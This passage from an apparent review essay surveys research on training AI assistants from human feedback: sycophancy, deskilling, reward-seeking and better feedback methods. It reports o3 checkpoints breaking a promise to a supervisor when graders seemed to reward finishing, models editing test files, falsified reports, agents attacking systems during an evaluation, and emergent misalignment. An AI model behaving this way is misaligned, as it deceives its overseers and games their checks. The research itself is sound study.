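| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
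| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise, take the first step or change their behaviour. The effect on willingness might be quite small, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.75 to −0.22. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

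Using a neutral tone instead of a warm, human-like one did not make a reply less persuasive. Labelling it as AI did not reduce its effect on people's view of the dispute either, although participants rated the same reply as better and more trustworthy if they believed that a person had written it. The effect was stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the affirming models as objective or fair. The main effects held across demographic groups and personality traits, whereas a small minority of vulnerable users had been singled out in the training experiments on user feedback.

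Cheng and colleagues measured the likely reward and the effect on the person in the same experiment. People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship, and those replies also made them more likely to return. A developer who trained a model on either the ratings or the likelihood of returning would therefore tend to reward those replies. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so their results show that such training would overlook the effect on people's willingness to repair relationships, but not how the trained model would behave.

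The size of the effect is harder to interpret because there was no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found people often took them as approval. The differences in the table could therefore come partly from criticism making people humbler, as well as from flattery making them surer of themselves.

In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. Some participants may have blamed themselves too much and benefited from reassurance. But the researchers assigned the models at random, so the affirming model raised people's confidence whether or not they were right. The researchers measured intentions straight after one conversation, so we don't know how many participants later apologised, or whether repeated flattery would have a larger effect or wear off.

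Cheng and colleagues measured how people judged their own conduct after the conversation had ended. This differs from the finding that raters made more errors after the model was trained with RLHF, because those raters faced more persuasive outputs and nobody tested whether their own judgement had changed.

### What people learn with an assistant's help

Research on human-AI teams used to focus on whether the pair did better than either member alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that on average the pairs did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Those experiments predate today's assistants and measured how well the task was done. More recent trials have tested what people can do once the AI's help is removed.

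Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 experienced programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with the library. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those without it. That difference is 15% of the available marks, although the paper and Anthropic, which supported the research, both report it as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, presumably because the group without AI had met more errors and had to fix them. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, since some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone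 with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
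| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in both the first and last rows submitted code that the assistant had written. Their finished tasks alone would show hardly any difference between them, but their quiz scores were 47 points apart. The groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked follow-up questions may already have been keener to learn. Participants were told to finish as fast as possible for a fixed fee of $150, so they had little reason to study the library.

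*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked through a series of fraction problems or reading questions, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the answers to the fraction problems, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

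| Trial | People analysed | Solved without help, AI group and control group | Skipped, AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but the AI group could meet this threshold by copying answers. The rule excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group. In the second trial, they screened everyone with a test before the assistant appeared. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

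In that second trial, 61% of the AI group reported that they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group. This suggests that asking for answers does more harm than asking for hints, but participants again chose how to use the assistant. Those in the AI group who never used it solved 89%, well above the control group, although the earlier test had found no significant difference between the groups. These non-users presumably differed from the control group in some other way, such as how much they cared about the task.

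Liu and colleagues tested people right after 10 to 15 minutes with the assistant, so they can't say whether the effect lasts a day or grows over months of use. The effect may also reflect missed practice rather than the loss of an ability people already had. Evidence that experienced professionals lose skills is so far mostly observational, as in a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

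Other studies also suggest that the kind of help matters. Liu and colleagues report that Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4's help with maths practice harmed high-school students' later unaided results, but that a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who relied more on a simulated assistant developed less skill, particularly when they did less reasoning of their own. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes that discouraging people from leaving whole answers to AI may preserve what they would have learned without it, but that getting them to learn more than that is a further challenge.

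### When lost skill lowers the team's result

Missed learning can eventually lower the joint score too. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models how a person's skill and how much they delegate change over time. In the model, skill grows through practice and decays through delegation, and people delegate more when the AI currently does better than they do. The paper proves that AI help can raise performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than it would have been without the AI.

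Suppose the assistant answers 85% of refund questions correctly. A new worker gets 80% right and would reach 95% after a year of practice. She gets better results on her first day by sending the assistant's drafts unchanged, so she keeps doing that, never practises, and still gets 85% a year later. A colleague who starts at 86% has no reason to delegate and reaches 95% with practice. A six-point gap in starting skill leads to a ten-point gap in results. The company's score for the first worker rises when she starts sending the drafts, even though doing so stops her from learning.

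The outcome depends on how good the assistant is. If it answers 97% of questions correctly, even a fully trained worker can't match it, and customers get better replies on ordinary days when the worker delegates to it. This will probably be true of more work as assistants improve. The worker's skill would then matter mainly when the assistant is unavailable or makes a mistake that someone has to notice. Shen and Tamkin stress noticing mistakes, because programmers who check AI-written code must be able to find errors, and this is the skill their participants had lost most. Liu and colleagues add that some skills are worth having because others build on them, as algebra builds on fractions.

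### Systems trained on the team's result

Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-5. Both are commercial models, and neither team trained its model further on how well people performed with it. Their trials show what a joint score leaves out, but directly testing the effects of training on such a score would require a model trained on it.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that chose how to help people as they made a series of decisions about which exercises to prescribe. For each decision, it chose among four types of assistance, which included showing a recommendation with an explanation, showing an explanation alone, and waiting for the person to ask. The researchers first collected data from 142 people who received these types of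 help at random. They then used Q-learning, which estimates from such data how much future reward each action tends to bring in each situation. They trained one policy to make the decisions people reached with the system accurate and another to improve how well people answered questions afterwards.

In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, the policy trained for joint accuracy consistently led to more accurate decisions than the alternatives. The person and the AI together sometimes did better than either alone. The policy trained for learning led to significantly more learning than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people who don't particularly enjoy demanding thought.

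Training on the joint result therefore worked as intended here, and there is only weak evidence that it reduced how much people learned. That could mean that the accuracy policy did little harm or that the learning policy did little good. Buçinca and colleagues partly favour the second explanation, because tests of learning gave the system a weak signal and none of the available types of help reliably taught people much.

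Experiments on physical skills have found larger differences. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied shared control, in which a computer adjusts a driver's commands. The standard method blends the driver's actions with an expert's. The paper's alternative also steers the driver towards situations that seem good for learning. It identifies them by comparing the reward the driver can expect with and without help. If the two are about equal, the situation is either too easy or too hard to teach much.

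In driving simulators, 60 people practised racing or parallel parking. In the largest difference found, the new method improved unaided skill seven times as much as standard blending. Drivers who used the new method also had half as many collisions as those who practised alone. Standard blending is designed for good performance with help but does not learn from what the driver and assistant achieve together, so the comparison with it is also indirect.

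In a simulated part of the same study, Srivastava and colleagues had artificial students learn to land a spacecraft in a computer game. One competing method used reinforcement learning to train the assistant on the reward earned during assisted flight, while keeping its actions close to the student's. Students trained with this method did well with help but flew significantly worse on their own than students trained with the new method. This is fairly direct evidence that training an assistant on the score earned with help can neglect the student's own skill, although the students were programs.

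A developer can also leave assisted performance out of the reward. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, define a coach's reward as how well the learner would do if the coach stopped helping at that moment. Calculating this during training takes a lot of computation, so they used simulated learners with a known skill level and rewarded the coach whenever that level rose. The simulated beginners learned mostly from success and the more skilled ones more from failure, so the coach had to learn when to let a learner crash.

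The new AI coach was tested on 33 people learning to race a simulated drone. After 40 minutes of practice, those using it had cut their lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for those using two other AI coaches. The exact figures are uncertain because each group was so small. The coach's training also relied on assumptions about how people learn.

These pilots had come to learn, so a coach that let them crash served their aims. But a support worker who only wants to get through the day's chats might reasonably object to an assistant that held back an answer so she could practise.

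## Do models learn to pursue the reward itself?

Suppose the support desk's assistant has learned to send replies like draft A. It may do this out of habit, because warm promises scored well in training, or because it has worked out that the raters can't see the refund policy. To find out which, the company could change what the assistant believes about its raters and see whether its replies change.

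| Assistant | Reply if it believes raters can't see the policy | Reply if it believes raters can see the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Has a habit of making warm promises | A | A |
| Writes whatever it expects raters to reward | A | B |
| Tries to get the customer the refund | B | B |

An assistant is reward-seeking only if it writes whatever it expects raters to reward. If the company gave its raters the policy, a reward-seeking assistant would send draft B, and so would one that tries to help. The two might still behave differently in chats they expected nobody to grade.

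A model can hack its reward without pursuing the reward itself. The robot hand that only seemed to hold the ball had no concept of a rater. The models that learned to deceive certain simulated users may also have relied on habits that those users' messages triggered.

### Does training on reward make reward the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued against expecting reinforcement learning to produce systems whose main goal is reward. Such a system would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. According to Turner, reward instead strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action.

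Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its responses to them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward. But thoughts about the button have never led to reward, so training has given the robot no drive to press it.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching the bin, and the bin is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching bins and for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce animals that pursue this as their goal.

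The argument that models do learn to pursue reward rests on the variety of tasks in modern training. Working out what the grader will reward can help in every task, whereas a habit such as binning rubbish helps in only one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal. A system with some other goal would first have to reason that pleasing the grader serves that goal.

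*Physics of RL*, an essay on LessWrong, turns the argument about variety into a toy model. The average reward on a task is

p × r_grader + (1 − p) × r_habit

Here p is the chance that the model reasons about its grader, r_grader is its average reward when it does, and r_habit is its average reward when it acts from habit instead. Training raises p as long as r_grader is higher than r_habit, but it also improves the habits, which raises r_habit. If r_habit reaches r_grader before p has grown much, reasoning about the grader no longer earns more reward, and p stays low.

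Training on more tasks can change whether grader-tracking or habits dominate. Suppose that a tenth of any increase in grader-tracking on one task carries over to each of the others, while habits don't carry over. With 101 tasks, grader-tracking then grows 11 times as fast as with one task (1 + 100 × 0.1), and each habit grows no faster than before. The less often a model reasons about its grader at the start, the more tasks it takes for grader-tracking to dominate.

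The model assumes that reasoning about the grader helps at first and transfers well to other tasks. The essay acknowledges that several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, and that a system could earn high reward indefinitely from a memorised table of good actions. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between tasks, so usefulness across tasks isn't unique to reward-seeking.

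Turner had partly anticipated this argument, conceding that many different tasks might each strengthen reward-based thinking, though they would also strengthen the tendency to do the rewarded activities. Turner had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. This gap matters because such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders. It can reason about them from the start of reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen that reasoning.

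### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a way to measure reward-seeking. They trained two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

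Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. The researchers instead trained each copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that treated the belief as fact. The documents described what people and graders prefer but never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

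Changing only one belief also gave misleading results. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each copy two conflicting preferences. In one copy, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and users prefer loops. In the other copy, these preferences are swapped. The measure is

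gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. A habit of writing loops produces no gap, because both copies would keep doing it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always showed which party each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

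### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. All came from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law.

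Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader over each of the other three authorities more strongly than earlier checkpoints did. The gaps between the other three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about any authority. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some longer ones.

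Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this test, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
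|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. In one transcript, the late checkpoint restated that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote that the grader would fail an honest refusal, and broke the promise.

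The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that the checkpoint's usual behaviour already depended on expecting a reward for finishing the task. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, had similar results.

Researchers had already noticed o3 reasoning about its graders during the same run. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that explicit reasoning about reward increased during training, even in tests where total reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched for the grader more often. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high as before. But more reasoning about oversight and reward did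 not always mean more misbehaviour. In one of these tests, where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, such reasoning increased while the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated without a significant net change.

### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. A program rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. If they had learned only to do that, their beliefs about which coding style a grader prefers should not have affected their behavior much.

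In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b reasoned about reward more openly and learned to seek it faster. These figures are for one coding style on short Python tasks, but most of the other evaluations also showed an increase.

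Agents have shown a similar interest in graders outside such experiments. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents that attacked another company's systems during an evaluation were most often trying to learn how the evaluation was scored (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Would human approval have the same effect?

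The o3 results come from a single training run, and the grader in the documents was a program that scores code. People who rate chats give vaguer signals. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model might follow simple habits about what satisfies users, but reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. The claim that training on thumbs-up clicks or raters' choices would make a model reward-seeking is therefore an inference.

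The inference has some support. Højmark and colleagues cite Marks and colleagues (2025), who taught a model what reward models prefer and found that it then behaved accordingly. So beliefs about reward models can affect a model's behavior, although that experiment instilled the beliefs on purpose. A direct test would give two copies of a chat model opposite beliefs about what raters reward, for instance before and after RLHF.

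The method also has limits. Each copy is a new model, so the researchers have to assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. Some copies recalled those beliefs less reliably in complex tasks, so a small gap might mean either that the model does little reward-seeking or that it failed to recall the belief.

The checkpoints may also differ from the o3 that people used. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that falsified reports fell from 95.2% of samples at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the deployed model, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The researchers don't yet know whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing such reasoning down.

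Researchers disagree about whether models pursue reward in everyday use. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes reflexes learned through reward from flexible pursuit of reward, and argues that the annoying behaviour people see in ordinary coding looks like reflex. Telling a model that the user dislikes this behaviour often doesn't stop it, as it would if the model were trying to please the user. In the comments, a critic who had worked on the July study replied that models regularly reward-hack in ordinary coding. Both could be right, since a model can reward-hack out of habit. The essay's author also accepts that in some settings models adapt to what they believe graders want.

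These results count against part of Turner's claim, but not all of it. The late o3 checkpoint put the grader's wishes above the leadership's, but it may have done so to serve another goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. The measurement can't distinguish that motive from wanting reward for its own sake. Either way, the checkpoint kept its promise mainly when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

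### When reward hacking spreads

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) showed that a model rewarded for unintended shortcuts can also start to misbehave in situations unlike those it trained on. According to Højmark and colleagues, this happens because the model comes to treat getting the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

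Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found it earlier in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. Those models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

Ordinary RLHF did not fully repair the model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that some of its misbehaviour remained but depended on the context. They produced a similar effect on a small scale by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. The rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%, when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code.

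Reward-seeking doesn't always come with this wider misbehaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on the o3 run and found none. However, successful reward hacking had stayed very rare in that part of o3's training, so the model had little of it to generalise from.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues substantially reduced the spread by telling the model during training that the shortcut is permitted, a technique called inoculation prompting. Taking the shortcut then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to learn to please the grader against its developers' wishes. Anthropic has used the technique to train its own models.

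Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on models that learned by imitating flawed examples. In one experiment, every example was a program written to pass one visible test without solving the problem. The researchers added an instruction to each training prompt, such as one saying the code should work only on that test, and left it out after training. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, even though this training used only cheating solutions.

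They also tried it on sycophancy. A small model trained on maths conversations in which the user's answer was always right began to agree with wrong answers too. Adding a note to the training prompts that the user's solution was correct usually reduced this. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions to praise the user mostly failed to reduce sycophancy.

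A prompt that permits bad behavior during training can later trigger misalignment on unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt saying that it answers trivia wrongly but is otherwise truthful. When they later restored that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The lower figure is probably more relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs. Training on written reasoning as well as answers also reduced the effect in some of their experiments.

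Wichers and colleagues note that developers must know about a fault before they can write a prompt that permits it. During training, the support company could add an instruction to promise automatic refunds, but only if it had already noticed that draft A's promise was false.

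## Can better feedback close the gap?

KL penalties and ensembles limit how strongly training optimises for a flawed judgement, and inoculation prompting limits what else a model learns when it exploits one. None of these methods would lead a rater who can't see the refund policy to reject draft A. To get better judgements, a developer can ask people at a different time, help them check what they're judging, interpret their behaviour differently, or change who judges and by what standard.

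### Asking after the outcome

A rater who reads draft A has to guess whether the refund will arrive, and the draft influences that guess. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people generally judge unfinished behaviour by imagining how it is likely to end.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing people the outcome of a conversation before they give feedback on it. Real outcomes can take weeks and can hurt someone, so the method simulates them. The assistant talks to a user, the user makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and then an evaluator judges the conversation. The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF.

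Most of the experiments took place in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It chose a product, learned whether the product met the requirement, and then picked the better of two shops' chatbots. For comparison, Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots on choices between chatbots that the customer made before learning the outcome.

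They scored true utility as −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

| Feedback used to train Llama-2-7B with PPO | Simulated satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
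|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, using answers the models had written in advance. Participants rated the service, learned whether their product met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers also said whether they would keep or return the product.

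| | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two models. This result is good evidence that hindsight changes what people think of an assistant, although nobody spent their own money. It is weaker evidence about training on people's hindsight, because the training feedback came from a simulated judge. In a separate check, that judge agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 74%.

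The simulation may also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't need the assistant's conversation as input, so the assistant can't gain by distorting the simulator's predictions. Results were only slightly worse with a much weaker simulator, which supports them. But an assistant could still steer customers towards products whose results the simulator predicts too favourably. At the support desk, a simulator that modelled refunds as automatic would show draft A's promise being kept. The shop is an easy case, because a table of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution.

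Simulated customers can be wrong too. Binz, Akata and colleagues report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) that training a text predictor to be an assistant makes it resemble people less.

Even an accurate simulation can leave out the options a user didn't choose. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant recommended one for $950, called it the only suitable option and didn't mention a $770 model with the same feature. The customer would learn only about the dishwasher they bought, so they would be satisfied in hindsight, although the true utility was 0.81. RLHS therefore helps when people misjudge consequences that appear soon and can be simulated, but it gives an assistant little incentive to reveal alternatives the user never hears about.

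### Helping raters check

Some faults are already in the output when the rater reads it, but the rater lacks the time or knowledge to spot them. An AI can help the rater find them.

OpenAI tried to improve feedback with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors in code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and rank critiques of the altered programs, then trained CriticGPT on those rankings. When the errors were ChatGPT's rather than inserted, contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who edited its comments caught about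 as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Later trials have tested what kind of help works. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check the factual accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI with a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, and the researchers used those sentences to test several kinds of help.

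Showing raters only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no harm on the others. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on the sentences it had judged correctly but significantly worse on the rest, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The best procedure used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and, for the remaining sentences, a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. It reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set.

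The benefit didn't last when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who now had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters significantly worse. So a company would have to keep testing its raters with and without help.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, also found that an AI's suggestions helped people mostly when the AI was right. On questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that wasn't statistically significant. Raters who supervise an AI need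 to catch its mistakes, and seeing its suggestions did little to help people do that.

At the support desk, a rater's assistant should therefore quote the relevant paragraph of the refund policy and let the rater decide. Without the policy, the assistant can only make the rater more confident, not more accurate.

### Letting two AIs argue

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent is looking for its flaws.

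In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. They arranged the questions so that about half of the judges would start with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from significant.

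One-sided advice can make people's judgments less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single AI adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. An ordinary chatbot resembles the single adviser because nobody argues the other side.

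Debate doesn't stop style from swaying raters, though. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that slanted argument moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side it favoured, whether or not that side was right.

These trials tested people on finished arguments. Training is harder, because the model can learn what persuades its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with AI judges in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether its answers were right. When the judge saw only the solution, its verdicts became less accurate as training continued, and the model's own accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When another copy of the model was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution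 was wrong, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained on the known answers reached 77.3%.

The absence of a fall in accuracy matters more than the small difference in its peak, because a developer who can't measure the true objective doesn't know when to stop. But debate worked only when critiques had a length limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A critic can also check answers in maths, but often can't for questions of taste or personal advice. Debate can expose a fault that one side can find and explain, but if neither side has the refund policy, they will argue about draft A's tone.

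### Treating behaviour as evidence

RLHF takes a person's approval as something to maximise. An assistance game treats what the person does as evidence about what they want. In this model, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ is the goal, which only the human knows at first. After seeing an action, the assistant updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

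P(θ | a_H) ∝ P(a_H | θ) × P(θ)

A goal becomes more likely if people with that goal often act as this person did.

Suppose the customer who paid twice wants either a refund or a credit on the next bill, and the assistant estimates a 60% chance that it's a refund. The right choice earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 10 because someone has to reverse it, and asking deducts 1 point for the customer's time.

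| Assistant's choice | Customer wants a refund (60%) | Customer wants a credit (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange a refund now | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Arrange a credit now | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| Ask, then act | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The assistant does best to ask a question until it is more than 95% sure. It also gains nothing by fooling the customer, because its reward depends on θ rather than on the customer's rating. RLHF that scores single replies gives a question little credit for the better action that follows, unless the rater thinks ahead.

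For a long time, researchers could solve such games only in very small worlds, with perhaps ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. Each correct block added 1 point and each wrong one subtracted 1, whoever placed it.

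An assistant trained with standard PPO built essentially nothing, because it had to learn both to guess the plan and to act on the guess from the same noisy reward. Rewarding it for the blocks it placed helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the player from building so that it can place the blocks itself. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both the plan and the player's next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves. With a simulated player, it built about 27% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 200 to 158.

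Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues found full RLHF hard to apply to the game and didn't compare AssistanceZero with it, so the study shows that assistance games can work at this scale but not that they beat RLHF.

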